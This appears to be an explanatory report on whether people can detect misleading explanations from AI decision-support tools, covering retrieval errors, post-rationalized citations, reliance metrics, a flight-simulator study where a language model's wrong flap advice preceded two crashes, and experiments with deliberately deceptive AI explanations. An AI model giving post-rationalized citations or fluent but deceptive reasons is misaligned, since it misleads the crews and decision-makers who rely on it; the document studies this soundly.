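# Misleading explanations from AI decision-support tools, and whether crews can detect them

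## What an AI explanation is and how detection is measured

A decision-support tool recommends an action or a judgement, but a person makes the decision. AI tools of this kind now advise pilots, emergency teams, ship and battle-management crews and intelligence staff. Many run on large language models, which are programs that generate text, so they can give reasons and sources along with their advice. An explanation is the reasons a tool gives for its recommendation, presented as text, highlighted features of an image or cited sources. Designers add explanations partly to help people tell good advice from bad. However, explanations can also make a wrong recommendation look sound, and researchers have designed experiments to find out which effect is stronger.

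In an invented case, two engineers keep watch in the control room of a ferry. They are a crew, meaning two or more people with assigned roles who act together on a task. The ferry is entering a narrow channel when the cooling-water temperature of one engine starts to climb. A tool on the console recommends cutting that engine to half load and keeping it running. The reason it gives is that a slow rise points to a fouled cooler, and the source it cites is section 7.4 of the engine manual. According to the first of that section's two sentences, a slow rise suggests a fouled cooler and calls for half load. According to the second, a slow rise together with low coolant pressure means that the pump is failing and the crew must stop the engine. The setting is time-critical, meaning that waiting to check the advice can itself cause harm. The engine may seize while someone looks for the manual.

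### Where the recommendation, the reason and the source come from

Most tools that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and a language model writes its answer from them. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built such a system, modelled on commercial ones, and traced its errors to the stage that caused them.

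Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks, and a model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. Another language model ranks those chunks by relevance. The main model then receives the question and the top few chunks as text and writes the answer. On the ferry, the main model would write the recommendation, the reason and the reference to section 7.4 as one stream of words. This process does not guarantee that the reference depends on the passage or that the recommendation depends on the reason.

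The model may not receive the passage that contains the answer. If the cut between two chunks falls in the middle of section 7.4, the model may receive the sentence about half load without the sentence about coolant pressure. Leung and colleagues met this problem when they asked their system why the Philippines are prone to typhoons. The system retrieved a passage about the islands' location but missed the next one, which held the answer, because that passage used "the country" instead of "the Philippines". In another case, the software found the record of a defendant's eight-year sentence but ranked it too low to pass on to the model. The model then answered that a second defendant, sentenced to four years, had the longer sentence, while noting that it had no figure for the first.

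A model can also have the right passage and misread it. Given both sentences of section 7.4, it may apply the first even though the pressure is low. It may also add a claim that has no source, for instance that the crew last cleaned the cooler fourteen months ago. Asked to summarise a patient's medical history, Leung and colleagues' system produced a history of Parkinson's disease, when the records described a man in general good health before his symptoms began. Better search would not fix these errors. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which tested one retrieval system on question-answering tasks, attributes 32.5% of the errors to retrieval and 31.0% to the final model in cases where it had the correct evidence. The rest arose in the system's steps for judging and filtering evidence.

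Another kind of error leaves the answer intact but misstates where it came from. A language model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever passage looks close enough. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites either a document that states this or one that only praises Berlin's night life. Some systems are designed to work in this order, with the model answering first and a separate search finding a source afterwards. Even when the model writes the answer and citation together, the connection between them can be weak. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's correct answer about the actor who played the Joker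 into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

### Correct, supported, faithful, plausible

The ferry tool's advice can have any one of four properties without the other three. The recommendation is correct if half load is the right action. A claim is supported, or grounded, if the cited or retrieved source backs it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the recommendation. It is plausible if it seems convincing to its reader, whether or not it is true.

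| The only property that holds | What has happened on the ferry |
|---|---|
| Correct | The cooler is fouled and half load is right. The model drew this from its training, cited a page on fuel filters, and gave a reason that makes no sense to the engineers. |
| Supported | The cited manual does call for half load, but the edition is out of date and the engine should stop. The model never used the passage, and the engineers, who know the new rule, do not believe the advice. |
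| Faithful | The tool reports that it chose half load because those words appear often in last month's log. That is how the choice came about. The action is wrong, no document backs it, and the engineers dismiss it. |
| Plausible | The pump is failing. Section 7.4, read whole, calls for a stop, and the model attached the reference after settling on half load. The engineers have seen many fouled coolers and agree with the advice. |

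Definitions of a faithful citation differ. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The narrower sense in the table requires only the causal effect. A citation can therefore be faithful in that sense when the model worked from a passage that does not contain the claim, a case Wallat and colleagues also describe.

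The engineers can check some of these properties much more easily than others. They can check support by opening the manual, if they have a minute. The coolant pressure gauge, an independent instrument, gives them some evidence of correctness. They cannot check faithfulness, because a citation that guided the answer and one that the model added later can look identical on the screen. Plausibility is the only property they can judge immediately, so they are most likely to rely on it when time is short.

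An explanation can be accurate even when the advice it supports is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had three radiologists rate the medical accuracy of the statements in each explanation, whether or not the diagnosis was right. They call a wrong diagnosis with a poor explanation revealing, because the flaws can give the error away. A right diagnosis is confusing with a poor explanation and convincing with a good one. The misleading case is a wrong diagnosis with an explanation full of accurate statements. For one image, the tool wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave reasons that the radiologists rated highly. The statements in the ferry example are also accurate, since the temperature is rising slowly and a slow rise can mean a fouled cooler. An engineer who checks each statement and finds it true may still take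 the wrong action on the tool's advice.

### Confident wording, stated probability and measured accuracy

Explanations carry signals of certainty as well as reasons. "The cooler is fouled" sounds surer than "the cooler may be fouled", but the difference is one of style. In their research review, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that people take unhedged statements as confident, and that the human raters whose preferences help to train language models often favour confident-sounding answers, correct or not. Firm wording may therefore accompany both right and wrong advice.

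A stated probability, such as "85% likely", is a number the tool attaches to a particular recommendation. Measured accuracy is the share of the tool's recommendations that an evaluator finds were right. The two agree if about 85 of every 100 recommendations marked 85% are right. Even then, the probabilities may not help the crew. If a tool is right 80% of the time and prints 80% beside every recommendation, its stated probabilities match its accuracy, but they don't help the crew tell which recommendations are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats how well a tool's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones as a distinct property, called metacognitive sensitivity. Its mathematical analysis shows that people may decide better with a less accurate tool whose scores separate the two well than with a more accurate tool whose scores do not.

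### Trust, reliance and three rates

Trust is an attitude, which Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, define as a willingness to rely on AI in the expectation that this will help to achieve a goal under risk and uncertainty. They define distrust as hesitance to rely and put it on a separate scale, since a person can use a tool and still double-check it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload. An engineer whose ship is approaching a channel may follow advice that she does not much trust. Experimenters therefore measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do.

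Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Trust is calibrated when it is higher where the tool is more likely to be right.

An experimenter who knows which recommendations are right can measure reliance with three rates. The agreement rate is the share of correct recommendations that people follow. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. The recovery rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject and replace with the right answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement and recovery for reasoning problems with several possible answers, where a person can notice the tool's mistake and still choose a wrong answer. Engineers who reject a recommendation to run at half load and then stop the wrong engine have detected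 the error but failed to recover from it. With only two options, detection and recovery are the same. Some studies count failures instead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses "false trust" to mean the acceptance of wrong answers; despite its name, this measures reliance.

An agreement rate or a detection rate is easy to misread on its own, because a crew can score perfectly on either one without telling good advice from bad. It can detect every error by rejecting all advice, or reach perfect agreement by accepting all of it.

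### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in its modern form in the 1950s, combines the two rates. It separately measures how well an observer can distinguish two states of the world and how readily the observer answers yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for thinking about people who must catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to advice-taking.

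The idea is that each recommendation gives the crew an impression of soundness, which may be weak or strong. Right recommendations give stronger impressions on average. But impressions vary, some wrong recommendations look very good, and the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The crew accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

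d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 84% gives about 1, and a share of 16% gives about −1. A d' of zero means that the crew accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The position of the threshold is the criterion, written c:

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

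The criterion measures a crew's general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. It is zero if the crew has no bias, negative if it tends to accept and positive if it tends to reject.

As an invented example, suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right. A crew handles these without explanations, then handles a comparable set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
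|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 10 (50%) | about 16 (78%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught, of 20 | 10 | about 4 |
| Sensitivity d' | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Criterion c | −0.26 | −1.03 |

Sensitivity is still near 0.5, so the explanations have not helped the crew tell which recommendations are wrong. They have lowered the crew's threshold for accepting a recommendation. The crew now accepts about 88 recommendations instead of 66, and misses more than half of the errors it used to catch.

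Whether the crew is worse off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a right recommendation and rejecting a wrong one both count as successes, the crew's score rises from 66 to about 76, because right recommendations are much more common. An evaluation that reports only overall accuracy would record an improvement, although accepting everything unread would score 80. The crew accepts 16 more good recommendations, but also between 5 and 6 more bad ones. The explanations therefore do harm on balance if following a bad recommendation is more than about three times as harmful as refusing a good one. On a ferry in a narrow channel, it may be far more harmful than that.

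A different set of explanations might lead the same crew to accept 90% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. Sensitivity would then rise to about 1.8, and the crew would catch 14 of the 20 errors. Total acceptance would also rise, from 66 to 78, and a questionnaire could well show more trust in both cases. A rise in trust alone is therefore no evidence of discernment, because it is just as consistent with a crew that has become less vigilant as with one that has learned to recognise good advice.

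### From the worked example to real data

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the invented one. The team, led from the US Army Research Laboratory, asked 320 people recruited online to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases depending on the task and the prompt. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. People followed the predictions more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change. Their reliance on wrong predictions grew as much as their reliance on right ones, and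 in some conditions more.

Marusich and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced discernment. The worked example suggests some caution, because acceptance of wrong advice also rose more than acceptance of right advice there, by 28 points against 20, while sensitivity barely changed. Their breakdown was also exploratory, and the participants were lay people working alone on low-stakes questions. Their finding that explanations raised reliance without raising accuracy is better supported, because they preregistered those analyses. Extreme persuasion did not produce the most reliance, and people seem to have found it overdone.

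Berger and colleagues drew on broader data, four existing datasets with 16 kinds of AI explanation and more than 50,000 decisions. They found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected sensitivity, although they write that one might expect explanations to raise it.

The results of such studies depend heavily on which decisions the researchers count. Peters and Scharlau had 131 people sort images with advice from a simulated AI, whose accuracy the experimenters lowered for part of the session. Participants accepted 85.5% of the correct advice and 45.2% of the incorrect advice, which gives a d' of about 1.2 and a criterion of about −0.5, a leaning towards acceptance. But those figures include advice that matched what people already thought. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which the person had first reached the opposite answer. Across ten datasets without explanations, people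 switched to correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time. Those averages give a d' of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, a strong leaning towards rejection. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but much of the contrast probably comes from which decisions were counted. Counting only changes of mind requires a record of what people thought before the advice appeared, which a crew in an emergency seldom has time to make.

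Reliance is harder to measure with language models because most measures assume that a person accepts or rejects a single answer. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to score a user who is persuaded by a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation, or who follows the recommendation without being persuaded. If the ferry engineers went to half load but ignored the remark about the cooler and kept a hand on the stop button because of the pressure gauge, a simple tally would still count them as accepting the advice.

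Small numbers are the more common problem in studies of crews. The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so if a crew catches every error in a short session, the analyst cannot calculate d' without a correction, such as the half count that Peters and Scharlau add to every cell. Small numbers also make the detection rate unstable. In a simulator session with five wrong recommendations, catching one more or one fewer changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

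## A flight-simulator experiment with a mistaken language model

Small numbers also limit a flight-simulator experiment in which two pilots crashed after a language model gave them wrong advice. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested two cockpit assistants with 23 volunteer pilots. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Dynamic Object Language Labs, a Massachusetts company. The researchers expected developers to propose language models for cockpits because such tools are now easy to build, and wanted to know whether one would prevent accidents.

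### The two assistants and the task

The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, with a retrieval system that drew on the aircraft's manuals, YouTube videos on flying technique, and published information on runways and airspace. Pilots could type or speak a question at any time. A standing prompt specified the aircraft and the departure and destination airports, but the model received no live data from the flight.

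The other group had LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), which the team had built. LISA read the simulator's instruments, including airspeed, heading, fuel, oil pressure and engine speed, and compared the readings with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It issued short alerts in text and speech without waiting for a question.

The researchers assigned pilots to the groups at random, settling the assignments on the day to suit the pilots' schedules. The study was single-blind. Pilots knew that there were two systems, both with some form of automated help, but learned which one they had used only after rating it. They also knew from the recruitment material that the flights would recreate real accidents, so they had reason to expect trouble.

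Each pilot flew alone, using consumer hardware for Microsoft Flight Simulator. The volunteers averaged about 50 years old, and private pilots were over-represented. After ten minutes of practice in a Cessna 172, a common training aircraft, they went to a planning room, where they had unlimited time with charts, a web browser, an ordinary version of Claude and the aircraft's 419-page handbook.

They had to fly a fully loaded Beech G36, a single-engine propeller aircraft, out of Telluride, Colorado. The airport lies about 9,070 feet above sea level among much higher mountains. Thin air reduces both engine power and lift, and the researchers thinned it further by setting the temperature to 39°C. This gave a density altitude of 14,065 feet, meaning the aircraft would perform as if it were taking off from that height in standard conditions.

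### The first flight: a failing engine

On the first flight the engine was short of power from the start. The pilot could see this only on the tachometer, which showed 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the normal 2,650 to 2,700. Climbing away was nearly impossible, so the right decision was to reject the take-off. Each pilot had one attempt.

All eleven pilots in the control group took off, lost control and hit the ground at more than 100 miles per hour. In the LISA group, 80% avoided the accident. The difference has little to do with misleading explanations, because Arnold and colleagues report no wrong advice from the model on this flight. LISA received the engine speed directly. The model had no access to the tachometer, and a pilot who had not noticed the low reading had no reason to ask about it.

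The scenario follows an accident at Keene, New Hampshire, in October 2022, which killed a flight instructor and a commercially rated pilot. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Beechcraft A24R Sierra 200 N8020R, Friday 21 October 2022* gives the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The engine was turning at about 2,400 revolutions per minute instead of 2,700, and the two pilots probably did not recognise this during the take-off roll. The simulated oversight is therefore realistic, and having a second pilot did not prevent it at Keene.

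### The second flight: thin air and a canyon

The researchers then told every pilot that the engine had been failing and that they should have rejected the take-off. They reset the simulator with a healthy engine and allowed up to two attempts. To pass, a pilot had to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains.

This flight had several traps. Pilots normally take off into the wind, and a 10-knot wind from the east favoured runway 09. But that runway slopes uphill and leads straight into a box canyon, so runway 27, in the opposite direction, was safer. The flaps needed an unfamiliar setting. Even with the right runway and flap setting, the aircraft could in theory climb at only about 500 feet per minute. A pilot who sees the climb falter near the ground tends to pull the nose up, which reduces speed and can cause a stall.

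The simulated flight was based on a 2020 flight that crashed at Telluride, but was considerably harder. The crash killed an airline pilot with about 5,750 hours of experience and his passenger. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, he took off from runway 27 without difficulty, then turned east into the canyon before he had climbed high enough. It was 18°C that day, and his aircraft was about 300 pounds below its maximum weight.

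Every pilot with LISA climbed clear, compared with four of eleven (36%) in the control group. The other seven crashed. The alerts that Arnold and colleagues reproduce from one LISA flight cover most of the traps. LISA warned the pilot about runway 09, gave reminders to set the propeller and flaps, provided a climb speed, gave a reminder to raise the landing gear, and alerted the pilot when airspeed needed attention.

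Nine of the eleven control pilots did not use the language model at all on this flight. The other two used it, accepted its wrong advice about the flaps, and crashed. An average trust score for the eleven would have hidden the difference between the pilots who abandoned the tool and the two who wrongly trusted it.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the abandonment to frustration and lost trust, and many pilots did complain that the model was wordy. But the team did not measure trust between the flights, and a pilot struggling with an unfamiliar aircraft may also stop asking questions because talking takes effort. The nine did not detect the flap error because they never received the advice, and five of them crashed anyway.

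### How the flap error arose

Flaps are hinged panels on the rear edge of the wing. Lowering them slightly adds lift at low speed, so the aircraft leaves the ground sooner. It also adds drag, which slows the climb.

Many pilots learn in aircraft that take off in less distance with a little flap. The volunteers practised in one of these, the Cessna 172. According to Cessna's handbook for the 172P version, 10 degrees of flap shortens both the ground run and the total distance needed to clear an obstacle by about 10%. This advantage disappears in hot-weather take-offs at high altitude, according to the handbook for another version, the 172N. A pilot who trained near sea level could easily remember the rule and forget the exception.

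According to Arnold and colleagues, the handbook called for flaps up for the G36 in the simulated conditions. When asked about the setting, the model gave an answer suited to training aircraft. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), an account of Robertson's research, describes the advice as partial flaps. Arnold and colleagues think the model applied the general rule to this aircraft too.

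The researchers call this a hallucination, meaning false output from a language model, but they do not reproduce the answer or the passages the system retrieved. So it is unclear whether the search or the model was at fault, or whether the model gave the pilots a reason or a source. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wrong advice that sounds right than about the effect of a particular explanation.

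The advice was also close to the truth. In 2013 a Beech A36, a close relative of the G36, crashed after taking off from Flagstaff, Arizona, at a density altitude of about 9,000 feet. According to A36 handbook figures used in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the accident, the aircraft would have needed about 2,875 feet of runway with flaps up and 2,336 feet with 12 degrees of flap. To reach a height of 50 feet, it would have needed about 5,270 feet with flaps up and 4,552 feet with 12 degrees. Partial flap can therefore shorten the take-off of an aircraft in this family even at a fairly high airport. The density altitude in the simulation was about 5,000 feet higher, where the aircraft had little climb performance to spare. A pilot who knew the type might have found the wrong answer just as convincing as a pilot who knew only trainers would.

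### Why agreement removed doubt

Most of the pilots already believed that some flap was right, according to Arnold and colleagues. The model's answer confirmed that belief, and the researchers think it settled the doubts of pilots who might otherwise have kept checking. Pilots who asked about the flap setting probably had some doubt about it, and without an answer they might have consulted the handbook.

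Agreement is good evidence only when the two opinions are independent. Suppose a pilot is 70% sure that partial flap is right, and the only alternative is flaps up. An adviser that is right nine times in ten then recommends partial flap. If the adviser worked this out independently, the odds in favour rise from 7:3 to 63:3, and the pilot should now be about 95% sure. But if the adviser is only repeating the rule for training aircraft, it would have recommended partial flap whichever answer was right, so the pilot should still be 70% sure.

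If Arnold and colleagues are right about the cause, the experiment was close to the second case. The pilots had learned the rule in training aircraft, and the model had learned it from writing about such aircraft. A pilot in the cockpit could not see that both opinions had the same origin. Scientia adds that some pilots trusted the wrong answers because the model otherwise seemed knowledgeable. This is plausible, but the published study includes no statements from the two pilots to confirm it.

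Some measures of reliance would miss this kind of error. Berger and colleagues analysed advice-taking only among people who had first reached the opposite answer, so their analysis would have excluded a pilot who already favoured partial flap. The advice does not change that pilot's choice, but it can still do harm by ending the search for a better answer.

### Where the pilots could have caught it

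Pilots had the best chance of catching the mistake in the planning room, where they had the handbook and no time limit. Looking up a flap setting is routine preparation, but a pilot has to realize that the setting needs checking. Someone who has used the same setting for years may read the handbook for distances and speeds and skip the flaps. The ordinary version of Claude in the room could have helped or repeated the mistake, but Arnold and colleagues do not report what pilots asked it.

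A pilot could also have held the brakes on the runway and compared the model's answer with the handbook. The aircraft was standing still with a healthy engine, and the published procedure mentions no deadline for starting the take-off. Time became critical only once the aircraft was moving.

After that, the error was hard to detect. On the first flight, pilots could see the fault on the tachometer. On the second, a flap indicator would have shown only that the flaps were where the pilot had set them. The remaining sign was a poor climb, which thin air, the wrong runway or clumsy handling could also explain. Pilots had a second attempt, but even a first crash may not have exposed the error, because nothing in it pointed to the flaps.

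Pilots also make this kind of mistake without AI. In July 2024 a Hawker business jet ran off the runway at Telluride during an aborted take-off. AIN's *flap setting checklist failure led hawker excursion* (2026) reports that the NTSB named the crew's failure to configure the aircraft properly for thin air as the probable cause, and their failure to use checklists as a contributing factor. A checklist prompts the crew to check the setting even when nobody doubts it.

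### How far the conclusions hold

Arnold and colleagues write in their summary that the language model "led directly to two crashes". In their account of the results, they write more cautiously that the advice contributed to the pilots' loss of control. The second claim fits the evidence better, because the team did not repeat the take-off with only the flap setting changed, and the choice of runway and the handling of the climb could also have caused a crash.

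The results do not settle the matter either. Seven of the eleven control pilots crashed, so if the model had made no difference, two pilots picked at random from that group would both have crashed 38% of the time. The detection rate for wrong advice was at best zero out of two, but even if pilots in general caught half of all such errors, two pilots would both miss theirs a quarter of the time. The agreement rate is unknown because the team does not report how many questions the pilots asked or how many answers were right.

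The study's broader claim is that a naively built assistant can increase the number of fatal accidents. Testing that would require a group with no assistant, which the experiment lacked. The closest substitute is the nine pilots who ignored the model. Four of them climbed clear, while neither of the two who used it did. But the nine chose to ignore it, so they may have differed from the other two in skill or confidence.

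The evidence for LISA's advantage over the language model is much stronger. The size of the LISA group is unclear, since 23 volunteers minus 11 leaves 12, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number. The team left out pilots who refused to fly, which may explain the discrepancy. Even if the LISA group had only ten pilots, chance would produce a difference as large as the one on either flight in fewer than one in 200 experiments.

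The reason LISA did better is less clear. Arnold and colleagues emphasise that its alerts were succinct, accurate and timely, but the two tools differed in many ways.

| | Claude 3 Opus with retrieval | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the flight | Aircraft type and airports, plus whatever the pilot reported | Live instrument readings |
| When it gave advice | When the pilot asked | When conditions called for an alert |
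| Form of advice | Conversational answers, often long | Short alerts |
| Reference material | Manuals, videos, runway and airspace documents | Reports of accidents and near-accidents, as well as aviation documents |
| Wrong advice reported | Flap setting, to two pilots | None |

An experiment that gave the language model live engine data, or made LISA wait for questions, could separate these causes. The reference material may matter a great deal. Arnold and colleagues write that both tools had the same documents, but their list of what the language model could search does not include accident reports. LISA drew on such reports, and both flights recreated accidents that the NTSB had investigated. The team does not say whether it removed the reports on those two accidents from LISA's archive before the test. A fairer trial would include an emergency unlike anything in LISA's archive.

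The experiment also did not show whether pilots could catch a mistake by LISA. They did well largely by following its alerts, and the team reports no wrong ones, so pilots who obeyed every alert without question would have done well too. One inexperienced pilot did deliberately ignore LISA, then blamed it for not preventing the accident. If the team had included deliberately wrong alerts, it could have measured how often pilots detected them. Independent researchers would be well placed to run such a test, since Scientia reports that Robertson, president of Dynamic Object Language Labs, and his team are developing LISA into a line of products.

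The pilots also had no crewmate to question the flap setting or read out a checklist. They had only ten minutes to get used to the simulator, and they could not feel weak acceleration through the seat, as they might in a real aircraft. But they expected an accident scenario and had unlimited time to plan, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so its mistake is weak evidence of how often a new cockpit assistant would be wrong. But newer models still made this type of error in *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on simulated aircraft emergencies, where they sometimes gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook.

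## Experiments with deceptive and faulty explanations

Two of the flight-simulator pilots followed wrong advice, but the experiment could not show whether an explanation helped convince them. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers keep the recommendation the same and change only the explanation. They may give one group a recommendation alone and another the same recommendation with an explanation, or attach a faulty explanation to correct advice. Most participants in these experiments worked alone at a screen, with no emergency and little at stake. The results are therefore better evidence of how explanations affect judgement than of how often a crew would make mistakes.

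### A false verdict with and without a reason

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people in the United States judged whether news headlines were true. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise their rating after an AI system called the headline true or false. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. In both groups some verdicts were deceptive, meaning that the AI called a false headline true or a true one false.

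GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because", so it could produce an explanation for either side. They kept the explanations that were most relevant and least repetitive, and checked the facts and logic of each by hand. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ measurably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so style was little help to participants in telling them apart.

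A deceptive verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict therefore had the larger effect, and the reason increased that effect by a little under half. The comparison isolates the effect of the reason well because both groups received the same kinds of verdict.

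Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings, because they often support what people already think. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between deceptive and honest explanations was also not preregistered, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between verdicts with and without reasons.

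Personal qualities that might protect people from deceptive explanations gave little protection. Participants who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected by the explanations. Those who trusted AI more were more easily misled by verdicts given without an explanation, but their trust did not increase the additional effect of an explanation. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect that these people overestimated their knowledge.

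### Faulty logic as a warning sign

The logical validity of the explanations did make a difference. An explanation is logically invalid if everything in it could be true and the verdict still wrong. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. For these headlines, Danry and colleagues found no evidence that invalid explanations were more persuasive than the verdict alone. Some participants had probably noticed that the reason did not lead to the conclusion.

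This lets a reader detect bad advice without knowing much about the subject. Suppose the ferry's tool reports that the cooler must be fouled because the crew replaced the fuel filter last week. An engineer can reject that reason without opening the manual, since a new fuel filter doesn't imply a fouled cooler.

But valid reasoning can start from a false premise. The tool could instead say that a slow rise in temperature always means a fouled cooler, that the temperature is rising slowly, and that the cooler is therefore fouled. The conclusion follows from the premises, so checking the logic would only make the advice look better. But the first premise is false, because a failing pump can also cause a slow rise. To catch the mistake, the engineer has to know this about the pump or read the second sentence of section 7.4.

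Danry and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a chatbot defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It names two real manufacturing processes, freeze-drying and chromatography, and says that they release large amounts of greenhouse gas, though there is no evidence that they do. A reader who looks them up will find that manufacturers use both, and may take that as confirmation.

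The warning sign also failed for true headlines that the AI labeled false, where invalid explanations did not measurably weaken the deception. A tool that wrongly dismisses a real alarm makes the same kind of error, so a crew should not expect to catch it by noticing a weak argument. The result for false headlines also needs replication, because it came from one of several analyses of what strengthens or weakens the effect. Current models reason far better than GPT-3, so fewer of their wrong explanations are likely to contain an obvious break in logic.

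### When the advice is right and the reason is wrong

A faulty explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is correct. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. One group had no help, a second had AI advice without explanations, a third had advice with correct explanations, and a fourth had correct advice with incorrect explanations. The researchers measured how well people did with the AI and then alone.

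Incorrect explanations lowered performance in both stages. While people had the AI's help, incorrect explanations reduced the benefit of its correct answers. Participants had treated the explanations as lessons, so after the help ended, those who had seen incorrect ones did worse at the task and gave flawed accounts of how to tell the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, by analogy with experiments in which misleading information distorts people's memory and understanding.

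An agreement rate would not reveal this kind of damage. If the ferry tool correctly recommends half load but gives the wrong reason, the engineers who follow it count as successes. But they may also have learned a false rule, which they could apply the next time the temperature rises, with or without the tool. Spitzer and colleagues did not test whether misinformed people become worse at catching later AI errors, though they probably do. Their task required no prior knowledge, whereas a trained engineer has other knowledge that can help them resist a false rule.

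Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, found a more immediate harm. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with answers from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen answers were right, but six of those came with misleading explanations. The researchers put nine right answers first to build trust. In one odd-one-out puzzle, the AI correctly chose "flowers", but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

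The students were less accurate when the AI's correct answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one, so some of them must have rejected correct advice. The difference was large. A score picked at random from the good-explanation puzzles would be higher than one from the misleading-explanation puzzles about 79% of the time. Weaker students were affected more than stronger ones.

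The students' confidence did not fall significantly, and Cabitza and colleagues infer that they did not realise the explanations were misleading. That inference is shaky because average confidence did differ somewhat between the two conditions, and a study of 22 people can easily miss a real difference. The good and misleading explanations belonged to different puzzles, so some of the gap in accuracy may have arisen because the puzzles with misleading explanations were harder.

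These findings fit Danry and colleagues' results. In both experiments, people judged the advice partly by the reason given for it, accepting more bad advice when the reason looked good and rejecting some good advice when the reason looked bad. This is sensible if good reasons usually accompany right answers. It fails when a tool can produce a fluent reason for any answer, or gives a poor reason for an answer it got right some other way.

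### Written reasons for turning down a proposal

A similar effect appeared when people made real decisions instead of doing artificial tasks with news headlines and puzzles. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by a team from Harvard, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. The team had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts and the rest volunteers from the wider community, screen 48 proposals for a health equity competition. The evaluators worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the same kind of recommendation and a written rationale.

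Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without AI help. When GPT-4 recommended failure on an objective criterion, which evaluators could check against the application, a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement and were harder to check, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts showed the same pattern.

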